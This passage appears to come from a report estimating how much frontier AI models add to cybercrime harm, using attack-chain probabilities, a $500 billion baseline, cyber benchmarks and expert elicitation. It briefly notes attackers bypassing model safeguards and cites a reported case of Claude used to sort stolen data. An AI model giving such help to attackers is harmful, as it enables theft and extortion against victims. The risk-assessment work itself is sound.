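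Murray and colleagues put more weight on the likelihood of each step, which they think can identify bottlenecks just as well and may apply to more kinds of risk. The two approaches can identify different bottlenecks, because a slow but reliable step limits how many attempts are made, while a cheap step that usually fails limits how many succeed. The 10% rule would also find no bottleneck in an attack with eleven equally expensive steps, since each makes up less than 10% of the total cost. Yet if AI halved the cost of every step, the whole attack would cost half as much.

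Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish three ways AI helps attackers: it increases their capability, increases their throughput, and creates entirely new risks. New risks are the hardest to include in a list drawn from past incidents, however many incidents it covers.

### Attack chains

An attack chain is the ordered series of stages that an attack must complete to do harm. Where every stage is necessary, the chance of success is the product of the stages' chances:

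P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Each p is the chance of passing that stage for an attacker who has passed all the earlier ones. With five stages at 50% each, the attack succeeds about 3% of the time. If a model raises every stage to 60%, the chance of success rises to nearly 8%, so modest help at every stage can have a large effect.

Under this formula, perfect help with a stage that already succeeds 90% of the time raises the overall chance of success by only about 11%, while perfect help with a stage that succeeds 5% of the time multiplies it by 20. This is why a model that gives excellent advice on the easy stages may add little harm, and why Anterola and colleagues pay most attention to the physical and hands-on stages of a biological attack.

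Sometimes an attacker can pass a stage by any of several routes. If the attacker can try them all and the routes are independent, the stage fails only when every route fails:

p = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…(1 − rₙ)

Here r is the chance that a given route works. If three independent routes each have r = 5%, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. Adding the three chances gives 15%, which is close, but for three routes with r = 40% it gives an impossible 120%, when the correct figure is 78%.

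Murray and colleagues treat an attacker who can try only one route as a separate case. If there are three routes, each with a 5% chance of success, this attacker's overall chance is still 5%, because they can't try another route after failing. Before choosing a formula, an analyst has to know whether a failed attempt alerts the target or uses up the attacker's money.

A chain can combine both kinds of stage. If three necessary stages have chances of 50%, 5% and 40%, the attack succeeds 1% of the time. If the middle stage has three independent 5% routes instead of one, the attack succeeds nearly 3% of the time. An analyst who considers only one route will therefore underestimate the risk. Anterola and colleagues think this could happen with two stages of their biological chain, though they say experts still dispute how far the alternatives can replace one another.

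Adding stages does not always improve a model. Murray and colleagues split a stage until a specialist can estimate each part, but they stop if a further split would force the specialist to guess which method an attacker would use. A specialist may have a good idea of how often spies get into a network without knowing how they do it.

### Shared skill and shared causes

Multiplying the chances of passing each stage gives the right overall chance only if each one is conditional on passing the earlier stages. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and pass any stage 90% of the time, while the rest pass 10% of the time. The average for each stage is 50%, so multiplying the averages gives a 25% chance of passing two stages. The true figure is 41%, because most attackers who pass the first stage are skilled, and those who pass the first stage go on to pass the second 82% of the time. With five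 stages, multiplying the averages gives 3%, while the true figure is about 30%.

Conditional estimates solve this for the baseline, but a model can change who reaches the later stages. Suppose a model raises unskilled attackers' chance of passing the first stage from 10% to 90%, so that everyone now passes it 90% of the time, and gives no other help. The chance that the whole attack succeeds rises only from 41% to 45%, because many of the people who now reach the second stage are unskilled and fail there. An analyst who still used 82% for the second stage would put the new chance at 74%.

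Calculating each attacker tier separately avoids the mistake. The skilled group stays at 81%, the unskilled group goes from 1% to 9%, and the average is 45%. Anterola and colleagues make the stage probabilities in their biological chain depend on the attacker's tier, but they leave shared skill out of their cyber chains.

Alternative routes can also depend on each other, usually because they share a cause of failure. Suppose 10% of targets have poor security, and each of three routes works half the time against those targets and never against the others. Each route then has a 5% chance of success overall, as in the earlier example. The chance that at least one works is about 9%, rather than the 14% it would be if the routes were independent, because all three fail against a well-defended target. The routes may also all fail at once if the attacker uses the same AI account for all of them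 and the developer closes it.

### When one crime feeds another

Channels can overlap, just as stages can. Some criminals steal logins and sell them to others, who use them for extortion. Murray and colleagues faced this overlap in their login-theft scenario, because most of the harm occurs when a buyer uses the login. They added a rough estimate for later ransomware attacks and left out the other uses.

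In another invented case, thieves steal 100 logins a year, and each theft costs the victim $10,000 to clean up. Buyers use 20 of the logins for extortion, which costs each victim $1 million. An analyst studying theft would count $1 million for the clean-up and $20 million for the extortion. An analyst studying extortion would count 50 cases at $1 million each, including the same 20. The two channels add up to $71 million, but the real harm is $51 million.

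An attack tree prevents this. It is a branching diagram of the ways an attack can unfold, and each branch ends in one final outcome. The analyst multiplies the probability of each outcome, or how often it happens in a year, by its harm and adds the results. In this case there are three outcomes:

| Outcome | Cases per year | Harm per case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login stolen but never used | 80 | $10,000 | $0.8 million |
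| Login stolen and used for extortion | 20 | $1.01 million | $20.2 million |
| Extortion by some other route | 30 | $1 million | $30 million |

The total is $51 million, and each loss appears once.

The tree also shows harm that analysts can miss when they assess each channel separately. If a model doubled the number of stolen logins and buyers used the same share of them, there would be 20 more extortion cases and total harm would rise to $72 million. An analyst who assessed only the model's skill at extortion would miss this increase, because the model gave the extortionists no help.

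Anterola and colleagues currently add their pathways together as if they were separate, but they recommend an attack tree or a similar diagram for future versions of their model. Murray and colleagues considered detailed trees of the steps inside a typical company network but decided against them because they thought no single network could represent the rest, data on particular networks was scarce and specialists would have to supply too many numbers. A tree that links whole crimes needs far fewer numbers. Murray and colleagues suggest doing something close to this in the future by joining their login-theft model to one of their ransomware models.

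### Checking for gaps and double counting

An analyst can look for gaps by checking every attacker tier for each of the five changes: attackers, attempts, success, damage and reach. An entry of "no effect" should come with a reason, so that readers can tell the analyst considered the change and didn't just forget it.

Combinations that have never happened have a baseline of zero. Any multiple of zero is zero, so the analyst can't use a ratio to express what a model adds and has to estimate the new number of attackers and attempts directly. Murray and colleagues regard this as a different and harder problem than estimating a change in an existing crime, and they say their method can't handle threats nobody has thought of.

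Another check is to assign each incident in a recent sample to a channel. An incident that fits no channel suggests a gap in the list, and one that fits two suggests an overlap. The sample will be incomplete, because victims often hide attacks and criminals seldom publicize their failures. The analyst can also compare the sum of the channels with an outside estimate of total harm, but this is useful only if the channels were estimated independently of that total. Anterola and colleagues chose baseline figures that would make the ten pathways add up to the worldwide estimate, so the agreement is no evidence that the list is complete.

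The usual mistake within a chain is to count one obstacle at two stages. If the 50% chance of entering a network already accounts for the risk of detection, adding a separate 50% stage for avoiding detection wrongly halves the result. Murray and colleagues leave a stage out, or set its probability to 100%, when other stages already cover its failures. They often do this with preparation. An attacker who never finishes preparing makes no attempt, so that failure belongs in the number of attempts, while good preparation raises the chance of success at later stages.

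An analyst can also overstate the harm a model adds by counting new attempts without subtracting the crimes they replaced. If 50 of the 200 extra attempts in the toy case came from people who gave up a different fraud to make them, the harm from that other fraud should fall.

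## Measuring the cyber baseline and the help a model gives

For each channel on the list, the analyst needs two sets of numbers, one without the model and one with it. For cyber attacks, the numbers without the model come mostly from surveys of victims. The numbers with it come from tests of the model's abilities and from specialists' judgement of how much those abilities would help a criminal.

### Building the $500 billion baseline

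Published estimates of the yearly cost of cybercrime range from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions. In *Global Cybercrime Damages*, Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) reviewed 27 estimates for GovAI, 20 of which they derived from other people's data. They built a three-part composite estimate of about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion.

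| Part of the total | Source of the data | Estimate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses and public bodies: direct losses and response costs | UK government survey of 2,180 businesses, 2025 | $200 billion |
| Individuals: direct losses | Academic survey of about 10,000 American adults, 2020 | $200 billion |
| Prevention | Market researchers' figures for security spending, 2024 | $100 billion |

Direct losses are money that reaches criminals, including ransoms. Response costs are what victims spend afterwards on investigators, repairs, lawyers and so on.

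For the business part, the UK survey found that 43% of firms had a breach or attack in the past year and 16% of those suffered a bad outcome, such as stolen money or lost access to files. The worst incident cost these firms £8,260 on average. Multiplying the three figures and converting to dollars gives an average of about $726 per firm, including firms that lost nothing. Lukosiute and colleagues then multiply by 3 to cover each victim's other incidents, by 1.4 million for the number of UK businesses with employees, by 1.8 to add the public sector, and by 32 to scale from the British economy to the world's. The result is about $180 billion, which they round up.

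The calculation for individuals starts from an average loss of $49 per American adult in 2020, across six kinds of crime. Lukosiute and colleagues adjust this for inflation and divide by 30%, because the six kinds made up about 30% of cybercrimes against individuals in FBI data. They then multiply by 267 million American adults and by 3.8, the ratio of the world economy to the US economy, which gives about $207 billion worldwide.

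To estimate spending on prevention, Lukosiute and colleagues start with figures from three market research firms, which put worldwide security spending in 2024 at between $155 billion and $244 billion. They take $200 billion as a rough midpoint. Some of that money pays for responding to attacks, which the business part of the estimate already includes, so they assume that half goes on prevention.

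### How far to trust the total

Several of these steps are judgements. The table changes one at a time and leaves the rest alone.

| Changed assumption | New total |
|---|---|
| None | $500 billion |
| Each firm's worst incident is its only cost | $360 billion |
| All of a victim's attacks cost as much as the worst one | $1.5 trillion |
| The six surveyed crimes are 14% of cybercrime against individuals | $740 billion |
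| All security spending goes on prevention | $600 billion |

The factor of three used to account for other incidents affects the estimate most. Firms that had been attacked reported roughly 20 attacks a year on average, but the survey collected costs only for the worst one. Lukosiute and colleagues reason that a few bad incidents cause most of the damage, so the true factor is probably nearer to 1 than to 20. That is plausible, but the survey doesn't establish that the factor is 3. At a factor of 20, the estimated cost to businesses alone would be about $1.2 trillion, above the top of the published interval.

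The 14% comes from their table of inputs, which lists it as the 2024 share even though the calculation divides by 30%. They explain that they weighted by the number of crimes, as the original survey's researchers did, and acknowledge that weighting by money may be more correct. The survey did not cover investment and cryptocurrency fraud, which have grown a great deal since 2020.

The UK survey also has cost data from fewer than 80 large firms. "Large" means 250 employees or more, so the average could change a lot depending on whether the sample includes an employer of 100,000 people. The British officials who run the survey caution against extrapolating its costs at all. Scaling by the size of the economy adds another error, because criminals don't attack every country in proportion to its wealth. Ransomware seems to be less common in and around Russia, for example, probably because many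 gangs operate there.

Other estimates are worse or measure something else. RAND's 2018 economic models produced totals of $799 billion, $10.1 trillion and $22.5 trillion. The first two add up what attackers could destroy or steal, without accounting for how likely they are to do it, and the $10.1 trillion model treats every asset as vulnerable, including cornfields. The largest figure is extrapolated from about 900 incidents that were serious enough to enter a commercial database. Cybersecurity Ventures' *Cybercrime Statistics Worldwide* (2026) repeats the firm's prediction of $10.5 trillion for 2025, which includes lost productivity, stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations. The firm has been applying compound growth to a starting figure of $3 trillion in 2015.

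An extrapolation that NIST published poses a more serious challenge to the $500 billion estimate. It puts 2016 losses in the United States alone at $168 billion to $770 billion, while the American share of the business losses in Lukosiute and colleagues' estimate would be only about $50 billion. The two are hard to compare because NIST's data came from a 2005 survey, but the gap suggests that $500 billion could be too low as easily as too high.

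Lukosiute and colleagues also tried to check the figure for individuals by estimating what scammers earn, which should roughly match what their victims lose. They looked at compounds, many of them in Southeast Asia, where gangs force trafficked people to run online scams. Multiplying the number of workers by the monthly quotas that escapees describe gives $111 billion to $300 billion a year. An estimate based instead on the ransoms that gangs demand for a worker's release gives $0.7 billion to $35 billion. The team guesses that the true figure is between $35 billion and $111 billion. That range is compatible with $200 billion for all crimes against individuals but does little to confirm it.

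### What the baseline counts

The total leaves out stolen intellectual property, lost revenue, damaged reputations, victims' distress and harm to national security. Some of these can be valued in money. *Estimating the Social Cost of Corporate Data Breaches* (2026) adds the value of victims' lost time and healthcare to their financial losses, and estimates that identity theft cost more than $7 billion in the United States in 2021. Espionage is harder to include because victims may not know for years that anyone was in their network. In one Chinese campaign, Volt Typhoon, hackers kept access to some American infrastructure for at least five years.

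The total includes fraud that involves no hacking. Lukosiute and colleagues count it because police forces already see criminals using AI for fraud, and because fraud is often how stolen data ends up hurting people. As a result, much of the baseline for an expected-harm estimate has little to do with the abilities that hacking tests measure. The average American adult lost $49, including $38 to bank and card fraud and less than $1 to extortion, which included ransomware. A model that got much better at breaking into company networks might barely change the $200 billion that individuals lose.

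Firms pay the $100 billion for prevention whether or not anyone attacks them, so it doesn't fit the formula of attempts, success and damage. An analyst who divides the full $500 billion among attack channels is counting prevention spending, such as antivirus subscriptions, as damage from successful attacks. About $400 billion is a better starting point for that calculation.

The baseline figure already includes some AI-enabled harm, although Anterola and colleagues label it as describing a world without AI. The UK survey dates from 2025, and according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), attackers of large financial firms were already using AI to work faster from around the middle of 2024. The figure is therefore more suitable for estimating marginal risk than the effect of AI as a whole.

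A total also doesn't show how many attacks there were or how often they succeeded, and the formula requires both. Many combinations of attempts and success rates would produce the same $400 billion. *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events* (2026) notes that researchers have widely studied what incidents cost, but estimates of their likelihood remain largely qualitative.

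### Why the FBI's figures are a lower bound

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center takes complaints from victims of online crime, most of them American. In 2024 it received 859,532 complaints and recorded $16.6 billion in losses. Khalil's article for a security firm, *Cybercrime Statistics 2026*, gives the 2025 totals as 1,008,597 complaints and $20.9 billion in losses.

These losses are far below the worldwide harm because they come mainly from one country, mostly exclude the cost of response and prevention, and leave out victims who never complain. A former head of the centre said complaints represented only 10% to 12% of American victims in 2016. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* cites older surveys in which about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a consumer organization.

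Correcting for victims who don't report is simple but unreliable, because the result depends far more on the assumed reporting rate than on the losses the FBI counted. If 10% of victims report, their losses are typical and losses scale with the economy, the estimate for 2024 is $16.6 billion × 10 × 3.8, or about $631 billion. Lukosiute and colleagues think this may be too high, since people who lose more are probably more likely to report. A 90% reporting rate, which they call extreme, would give about $70 billion. For 2025, the 10% and 90% rates give about $794 billion and $88 billion, and a 4.8% rate would give almost $1.7 trillion.

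Losses reported to the FBI rose by 26% between 2024 and 2025, but this doesn't by itself show that AI contributed. The FBI would have recorded the same rise if crime had stayed the same and the share of losses that victims report had gone from 10% to 12.6%.

The FBI's report on 2025 was its first with a section on AI. About 4,400 complaints of investment fraud mentioned AI, with losses of $632 million, or about 3% of all reported losses. The true share is probably higher, because victims can mention AI only if they noticed it. But some of these frauds would have worked without AI, so their losses are not harm that AI added.

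All this limits what anyone can learn about a new model's effect from the totals. On a baseline of $500 billion a year, a 20% increase would add $100 billion, a 2% increase $10 billion and a 0.2% increase $1 billion. Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that the data are too incomplete to detect such changes directly. They suggest choosing representative types of attack and watching each for signs of AI use, such as machine-written code in malicious software, talk of AI tools on criminal forums, or fraud gangs hiring fewer people. A standing panel of specialists would then judge whether the combined evidence amounted to, say, a 20% rise in damage from that type of attack.

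### Choosing a risk indicator

A company deciding whether to release a model can't wait for any of those signs, so it has to work from tests. Murray and colleagues set three main criteria for a test result that is to serve as a risk indicator:

- It is unsaturated, meaning that the best models still score well below the maximum. Once they all score near 100%, the test can't tell them apart.
- Other researchers accept it as a sound measure. Murray and colleagues judge this partly by how often people cite it and whether it appears on influential leaderboards.
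- It is relevant to the risk. Its tasks should resemble what an attacker has to do, and specialists in the field should check the match independently.

The first two criteria can conflict. Developers try to score well on widely used benchmarks, and the answers to those benchmarks are more likely to end up in training data, so the best-established tests may saturate first.

For convenience, Murray and colleagues also required fixed scoring, because scores given by an AI model change when that model is replaced. They wanted realistic tasks that they could rank by difficulty. They kept two of some two dozen cyber benchmarks. Most failed the requirements, often because they consisted of multiple-choice questions or relied on an AI grader.

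Cybench has 40 tasks from "capture the flag" contests, in which teams break into deliberately flawed systems to find a hidden piece of text. It measures each task's difficulty by how long the fastest human team took to solve it. BountyBench tests whether a model can find, exploit or repair 40 real flaws from programmes that pay people for reporting security problems.

BountyBench has no reliable measure of difficulty, so the team had a language model rank the tasks in four ways. It scored each task, estimated how long a person would need, repeatedly picked the easiest task left, and repeatedly picked the hardest. The team merged the rankings by giving each task points for its position on each list, then had a cybersecurity expert rank a subset as a check.

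Scores on Cybench rose quickly. In May 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12.5% of it, or five tasks. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20% in early 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 60% later that year. On BountyBench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 5%, and the best result that Murray and colleagues list is 12.5%, for an OpenAI coding agent. Because these scores are all for models released in 2025 or earlier, an analyst today should treat Cybench as saturated unless a recent score shows otherwise, and should check whether BountyBench is also saturated before relying on it.

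Neither benchmark tests social engineering, which means tricking people into handing over money or passwords. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this gap and assume that skill at the benchmark tasks gives some indication of skill at the untested ones. That is a large assumption for phishing and most consumer fraud.

### An attack in 32 steps

A cyber range is a simulated network on which a model can attempt a whole attack. It is closer to a real attack than a contest task, which tests one skill at a time, because a real attacker has to combine many skills. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has a range called The Last Ones, which simulates a corporate network and takes 32 steps to complete. Folkerts and colleagues (2026) used it to test how far AI agents could get. Anterola and colleagues call it the best public stand-in for the kind of ability that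 companies' cyber thresholds describe, since it measures a whole attack under conditions that others can repeat.

The share of steps a model completes can be much higher than its chance of finishing the attack. Suppose a model passes each step 90% of the time and stops at its first failure. It will complete nearly 9 of the 32 steps on average, or 27%, but it will finish the attack only about 3% of the time. The table gives two more cases.

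| Chance of passing each step | Average steps completed | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72% |

A rise in reliability from 95% to 99% per step would almost quadruple the chance of a complete attack, but would only moderately raise the average number of steps completed. Real models can also retry a failed step, so a score on the range means little unless readers know how many tokens (the fragments of text in which a model works) the testers let the model use.

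The Last Ones also starts from a fixed point of entry, which makes results comparable but leaves out how an attacker gets in. Anterola and colleagues include entry in their general formula as a stage with alternative routes. Suppose phishing works against 10% of targets and a software flaw works against 5%, independently. An attacker who tries both gets in about 14.5% of the time. If a model then completed the rest of the attack in 20% of cases, the overall chance of success would be 2.9%.

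The range also has no security staff to respond to attacks. In a real company, somebody might notice the intrusion, close the account and rebuild the machines, and the attacker would have to start again or give up. The range therefore can't test how easily defenders would detect a model's methods, or whether the model can adapt when they respond. If defenders stopped half the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, the 2.9% would fall to under 1.5%. Defenders will have AI as well, though Lukosiute and colleagues expect large firms and rich countries to benefit from it more than small businesses, hospitals and poorer countries.

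Other differences make the range an underestimate. A criminal may need far fewer than 32 steps against a badly run network, and may take over when the model gets stuck. Criminals can also choose their victims, while a model on the range has to attack the one network it is given. Anterola and colleagues accept that the range does not directly estimate how often real cybercrime succeeds.

### Asking specialists what a score is worth

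Murray and colleagues use expert elicitation to link benchmark scores to numbers of extra crimes, since no formula converts one into the other. For each number in a risk model, they name a benchmark task and ask specialists what the number would be if that were the hardest task an attacker's AI model could solve. They ask the specialists to assume that the AI model solves this task and all easier ones more than nine times out of ten, and fails on most harder ones. The specialists should also consider what else such a model could probably do, beyond the task itself.

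They repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. Each specialist gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. The team then interpolates between these estimates. For example, specialists might estimate a stage's success rate at 20% if the model's limit is a task that took the fastest human team 30 minutes, and at 30% if the limit is a two-hour task. The estimate for a model whose limit is a 75-minute task, halfway between the two, would then be 25%.

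Once the curve exists, anyone can use it to get an estimate for a new model without convening the specialists again. The method assumes that a model that solves a hard task also solves all the easier ones, which real models don't always do. The curve also ends at the benchmark's hardest task, so once models can solve every task, the estimate stops rising even if their abilities keep improving.

Murray and colleagues tried this on their nine cyber scenarios. They divided the attacks into stages with MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that sorts hackers' actions into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network or moving from one machine to another. Most of the baseline statistics came from the previous two or three years, before many criminals used AI. Nine cybersecurity experts then estimated the effect of AI in a Delphi study, with a facilitated discussion between its two rounds.

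The nine experts assessed only one of the nine scenarios. For the wider set, the team used language models as simulated experts and had one human expert check their answers for implausible values. The results for the nine scenarios are therefore mostly estimates generated by language models of how much such models can help criminals.

### Where the experts disagreed

The human experts differed most over how many attackers there would be, how often each would try and how much damage each success would do. They differed much less over the chance of passing each stage, partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. If a stage already succeeds 60% of the time, AI can multiply that rate by at most about 1.7. The number of attackers has no such limit. If one expert expects it to double and another expects it to grow tenfold, their estimates of total harm differ by a factor of five even if they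 agree on everything else.

The experts also disagreed more as the benchmark tasks became harder, so the estimates are least certain for the most capable models, which are the ones companies most need to make decisions about. The experts' confidence in their own ranges varied widely, so the difference between one expert's narrow range and another's wide range may reflect temperament as much as knowledge.

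The simulated experts' probabilities stayed close to the humans', but their estimates of quantities were often much lower, so they predicted less total risk. The gap widened with task difficulty. The simulated experts also gave narrower ranges than the humans, especially for highly capable AI. Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth, since there is no outcome to compare them with. But if the same pattern holds in the other eight scenarios, the simulated experts' results will be lower and look more certain than a human panel's would have been.

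With those reservations, the risk models indicated that the best AI systems of late 2025 raised expected harm above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. Expected harm would be significantly higher still if AI could reliably solve every task in the two benchmarks. The help did not consistently favour either amateurs or skilled attackers. AI helped most with three of the 14 tactics: getting into the network, running malicious code there, and doing the final damage, such as encrypting files. The Last Ones leaves out the first of these, so range results may miss a good part of the help that AI gives.

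Murray and colleagues dropped the scenarios in which they expected AI to make little difference, so seven out of nine is not an estimate of how much of cybercrime AI makes worse. They also assumed that attackers had full use of the model's dangerous abilities, either by bypassing its safeguards or by using a modified copy of an open model. The increase would be smaller for a model with working safeguards.

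Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet. They published them so that other specialists could say which ones are wrong. In their method paper, they also suggest comparing predictions with what happens to cybercrime afterwards. If a risk model predicted ten times the damage and the yearly figures hardly moved, something would be wrong with the model. This comparison would expose a very large error, but because the baseline is poorly measured, a prediction of 20% more harm could be badly wrong for years without anyone being able to tell.

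### Trials with and without AI

The most direct way to measure a model's help is to give some people the model, withhold it from others and compare how well the two groups carry out an attack. Murray and colleagues call these uplift studies. They rate these studies, along with tests in which experts try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model, as the most comprehensive kinds of evidence. But they based their estimates on benchmarks because trials are expensive, apply to one model and go out of date when a new model appears. None of the uplift figures in their cyber study comes from such a trial.

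Trials are even more expensive when success is rare, because they need more attempts. In the toy fraud case, a model raised the success rate from 2% to 3%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance, a trial would need about 3,800 attempts in each group. If researchers instead tested a single difficult stage, and the model raised its success rate from 20% to 40%, they would need only about 80 attempts in each group. Trials are therefore more practical for the difficult stages of an attack than for whole attacks.

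A trial with volunteers can measure how much better people become at an attack when they have a model's help, but not how many more people would decide to become criminals or how many more attacks each would launch. The nine experts disagreed most about those last two numbers, and even a large trial would not resolve this.

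## Calculating annual cyber harm and testing the result

Anterola and colleagues run the whole calculation for a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic presented in April 2026. They estimate that if anyone could use such a model through a public API, it would add $67.9 billion a year to the harm from cybercrime, about 14% of the $500 billion baseline. Apart from the baseline and the model's score on the 32-step cyber range, nearly all the inputs are their own assumptions.

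The table lists the ten pathways. The columns through "baseline harm" describe a year without the model, and the last three describe the attempts the model adds.

| Tier and pathway | Attempts per year | Success rate | Loss per success | Baseline harm ($ billion) | Extra attempts | Success rate of extra attempts | Added harm ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Account takeover by phishing | 80 million | 10% | $10,000 | 80 | 20% | 12% | 19.20 |
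| 1: Off-the-shelf malware | 20 million | 10% | $20,000 | 40 | 15% | 12% | 7.20 |
| 2: Business email fraud | 2 million | 17% | $250,000 | 85 | 15% | 20% | 15.00 |
| 2: Ransomware, small firms | 500,000 | 20% | $550,000 | 55 | 10% | 30% | 8.25 |
| 3: Ransomware, large firms | 50,000 | 50% | $4 million | 100 | 10% | 60% | 12.00 |
| 3: Data theft and extortion | 25,000 | 50% | $4 million | 50 | 10% | 60% | 6.00 |
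| 4: Unknown flaws, well-defended targets | 2,500 | 20% | $50 million | 25 | 5% | 1% | 0.06 |
| 4: Attack through a software supplier | 700 | 10% | $500 million | 35 | 5% | 1% | 0.18 |
| 5: Disrupting critical infrastructure | 60 | 10% | $3 billion | 18 | 2% | 0.2% | 0.01 |
| 5: Compromise on a national scale | 12 | 10% | $10 billion | 12 | 2% | 0.1% | under 0.01 |
| Total | | | | 500 | | | 67.90 |

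In the first row, a 20% increase on 80 million phishing attempts is 16 million extra attempts. At a 12% success rate, 1.92 million of them succeed, and at $10,000 each they cost victims $19.2 billion.

The four pathways in tiers 1 and 2 add $49.65 billion, or 73% of the total. These are common, low-skill crimes. The range score affects only the two tier 3 pathways, which add $18 billion. Under the same assumptions, a model that never completed the range would still add $49.9 billion a year, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which completed it in two of ten attempts, would add $55.9 billion. If GPT-5.5 were already on the market, the marginal harm from releasing a model like Mythos Preview would therefore be $12 billion.

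That $12 billion depends on keeping the first four rows the same for every model. A model that is better at hacking may also be better at writing fraudulent emails, but the calculation includes no test score for that skill, so it can't show how models differ on the crimes that make up most of the total.

### Counting the attackers who are already there

The published total leaves out any gain to existing attackers, who could sign up for the same API. Under the paper's more general formula, if every attacker's phishing success rate rose from 10% to 12%, 96 million attempts would cause $115.2 billion of harm. That is $35.2 billion above the baseline, compared with $19.2 billion in the table.

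The next table repeats this for the three lower tiers. The recalculated figures are not in the paper.

| Pathway | Published added harm ($ billion) | Rise over baseline | Recalculated added harm ($ billion) | Rise over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account takeover by phishing | 19.20 | 24% | 35.20 | 44% |
| Off-the-shelf malware | 7.20 | 18% | 15.20 | 38% |
| Business email fraud | 15.00 | 18% | 30.00 | 35% |
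| Ransomware, small firms | 8.25 | 15% | 35.75 | 65% |
| Ransomware, large firms | 12.00 | 12% | 32.00 | 32% |
| Data theft and extortion | 6.00 | 12% | 16.00 | 32% |
| Total for tiers 1 to 3 | 67.65 | 17% | 164.15 | 40% |

Existing attackers account for the extra $96.5 billion. The $164 billion total is an extreme case that assumes they all use the model and gain as much from it as newcomers do. If half of them did, the total would be about $116 billion. Experienced criminals may also gain less than beginners. But the published figure is extreme in the other direction, since it assumes that existing attackers gain nothing. In that estimate, newcomers also succeed more often than established criminals. The obvious explanation is the model's help, which established criminals would presumably want too.

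The same correction doesn't work for tiers 4 and 5, where the low success rates describe only the less skilled newcomers whom the model attracts. Applying the 1% rate to skilled groups, who succeed 20% of the time against well-defended targets, would make the model appear to prevent almost $24 billion of harm. The paper assumes instead that a model at this level gives skilled groups no material help. The estimate is sensitive to this assumption. If the success rates of existing tier 4 and 5 attackers rose by a tenth, from 20% to 22% for example, the model would add $9 billion of harm, compared with the published $0.25 billion for those tiers.

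The calculation also keeps the loss per successful attack fixed. Lukosiute and colleagues cite a case that Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which an attacker had Claude search a victim's databases, pick out proprietary information and sort it by intelligence value. Such help makes each break-in more damaging. If losses per success also rose by 10% in the three lower tiers, the $164 billion would rise to about $222 billion.

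### Two success rates for the same intrusion

For attacks on large firms, the paper contains two very different success rates. The harm table uses 60%, because Mythos Preview completed the range in six of ten attempts. An appendix instead multiplies the chances of passing each stage of an attack:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.084

The stages are getting in, running malicious code, gaining administrator rights, moving to other machines, collecting data, getting the data out and doing the final damage. Anterola and colleagues say the two rates estimate the same quantity and leave the sevenfold gap as an open question. To test the chain, they varied the two stages that limited models most on the range, which were moving between machines and getting data out, but the result stayed between about 5% and 12%. Using 8.4% in the harm table would cut the tier 3 contribution from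 $18 billion to about $2.5 billion, and the total to $52.4 billion.

Part of the gap arises because the range gives the model a way into the network, while the chain includes a 60% chance of getting in. Without that stage, the chain comes to about 14%. The range also has no security staff to interrupt an attack. The stage values come from a different crime, ransomware against small and medium-sized firms. Murray and colleagues modelled that crime and put the chance of technical success at about 10% without AI. The chain's 8.4% is close to this, so it probably describes criminals working without a capable model.

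That raises a question about the baseline, because the harm table assumes that criminals without the model succeed against large firms 50% of the time. Large firms are generally better defended than small ones, so a rate five times higher is surprising. The choice has a large effect on the result. Since the baseline harm for each pathway is fixed, the published calculation amounts to:

added harm = baseline harm × share of extra attempts × (new success rate ÷ old success rate)

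For the two tier 3 pathways together, this is $150 billion × 0.10 × (0.60 ÷ 0.50), or $18 billion. If the old success rate is 10% instead of 50%, with more baseline attempts to keep the harm at $150 billion, the result is $90 billion. The total for the model would then be about $140 billion, solely because we changed the assumption about how often criminals succeed without it.

The GPT-5.5 result shows more plainly that the range score and the 50% baseline measure different things. GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts, a rate of 20%, well below the 50% assumed for criminals without it. If existing gangs switched to the 20% rate, the general formula would show annual harm to large firms falling by $84 billion. In practice, gangs would not use a tool that made them fail more often. The 20% is how often a model working alone takes over one simulated network, while the 50% is for criminals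 who choose their own targets and can draw on several people's skills. A fair comparison would have teams of people attempt the same range with and without the model.

Ten attempts are also too few to estimate the success rate precisely. For two successes in ten, Anterola and colleagues give an interval of roughly 3% to 56%, which includes the assumed human rate. The same method gives about 26% to 88% for Mythos Preview's six successes in ten. If we put the ends of that interval in the harm table and change nothing else, we get totals of about $58 billion and $76 billion.

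### A baseline fitted to its total

Anterola and colleagues fitted the ten rows to the $500 billion total, so the large share in tiers 1 and 2 is a modelling choice, as they acknowledge. This choice greatly affects the added harm. Each dollar of baseline harm from phishing produces 24 cents of added harm, compared with 12 cents for attacks on large firms and half a cent for attacks through software suppliers. Moving $50 billion of the baseline from phishing to supplier attacks would cut the added harm by almost $12 billion, even though the baseline would still total $500 billion.

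Some rows can be compared with outside figures. The table implies 100,000 successful ransomware attacks a year on small firms and 25,000 on large ones. Murray and colleagues gathered sources for their ransomware model, one of which reported about 2,500 attacks in the first quarter of 2025. Another reported that gangs claimed 600 to 800 a month. Those rates amount to 7,200 to 10,000 attacks a year. Such counts miss some victims, but they would have to miss more than nine in ten for the table to be right.

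Because the total is fixed, correcting that row means changing others. If there were 10,000 successful ransomware attacks a year, with the same mix of victims and the same losses per attack, about $143 billion of the baseline would have to move to other rows. If it all went to phishing, the model's added harm would rise from $67.9 billion to about $83 billion. Finding less ransomware would then make the model look more dangerous, which is a good reason to estimate each row from its own evidence.

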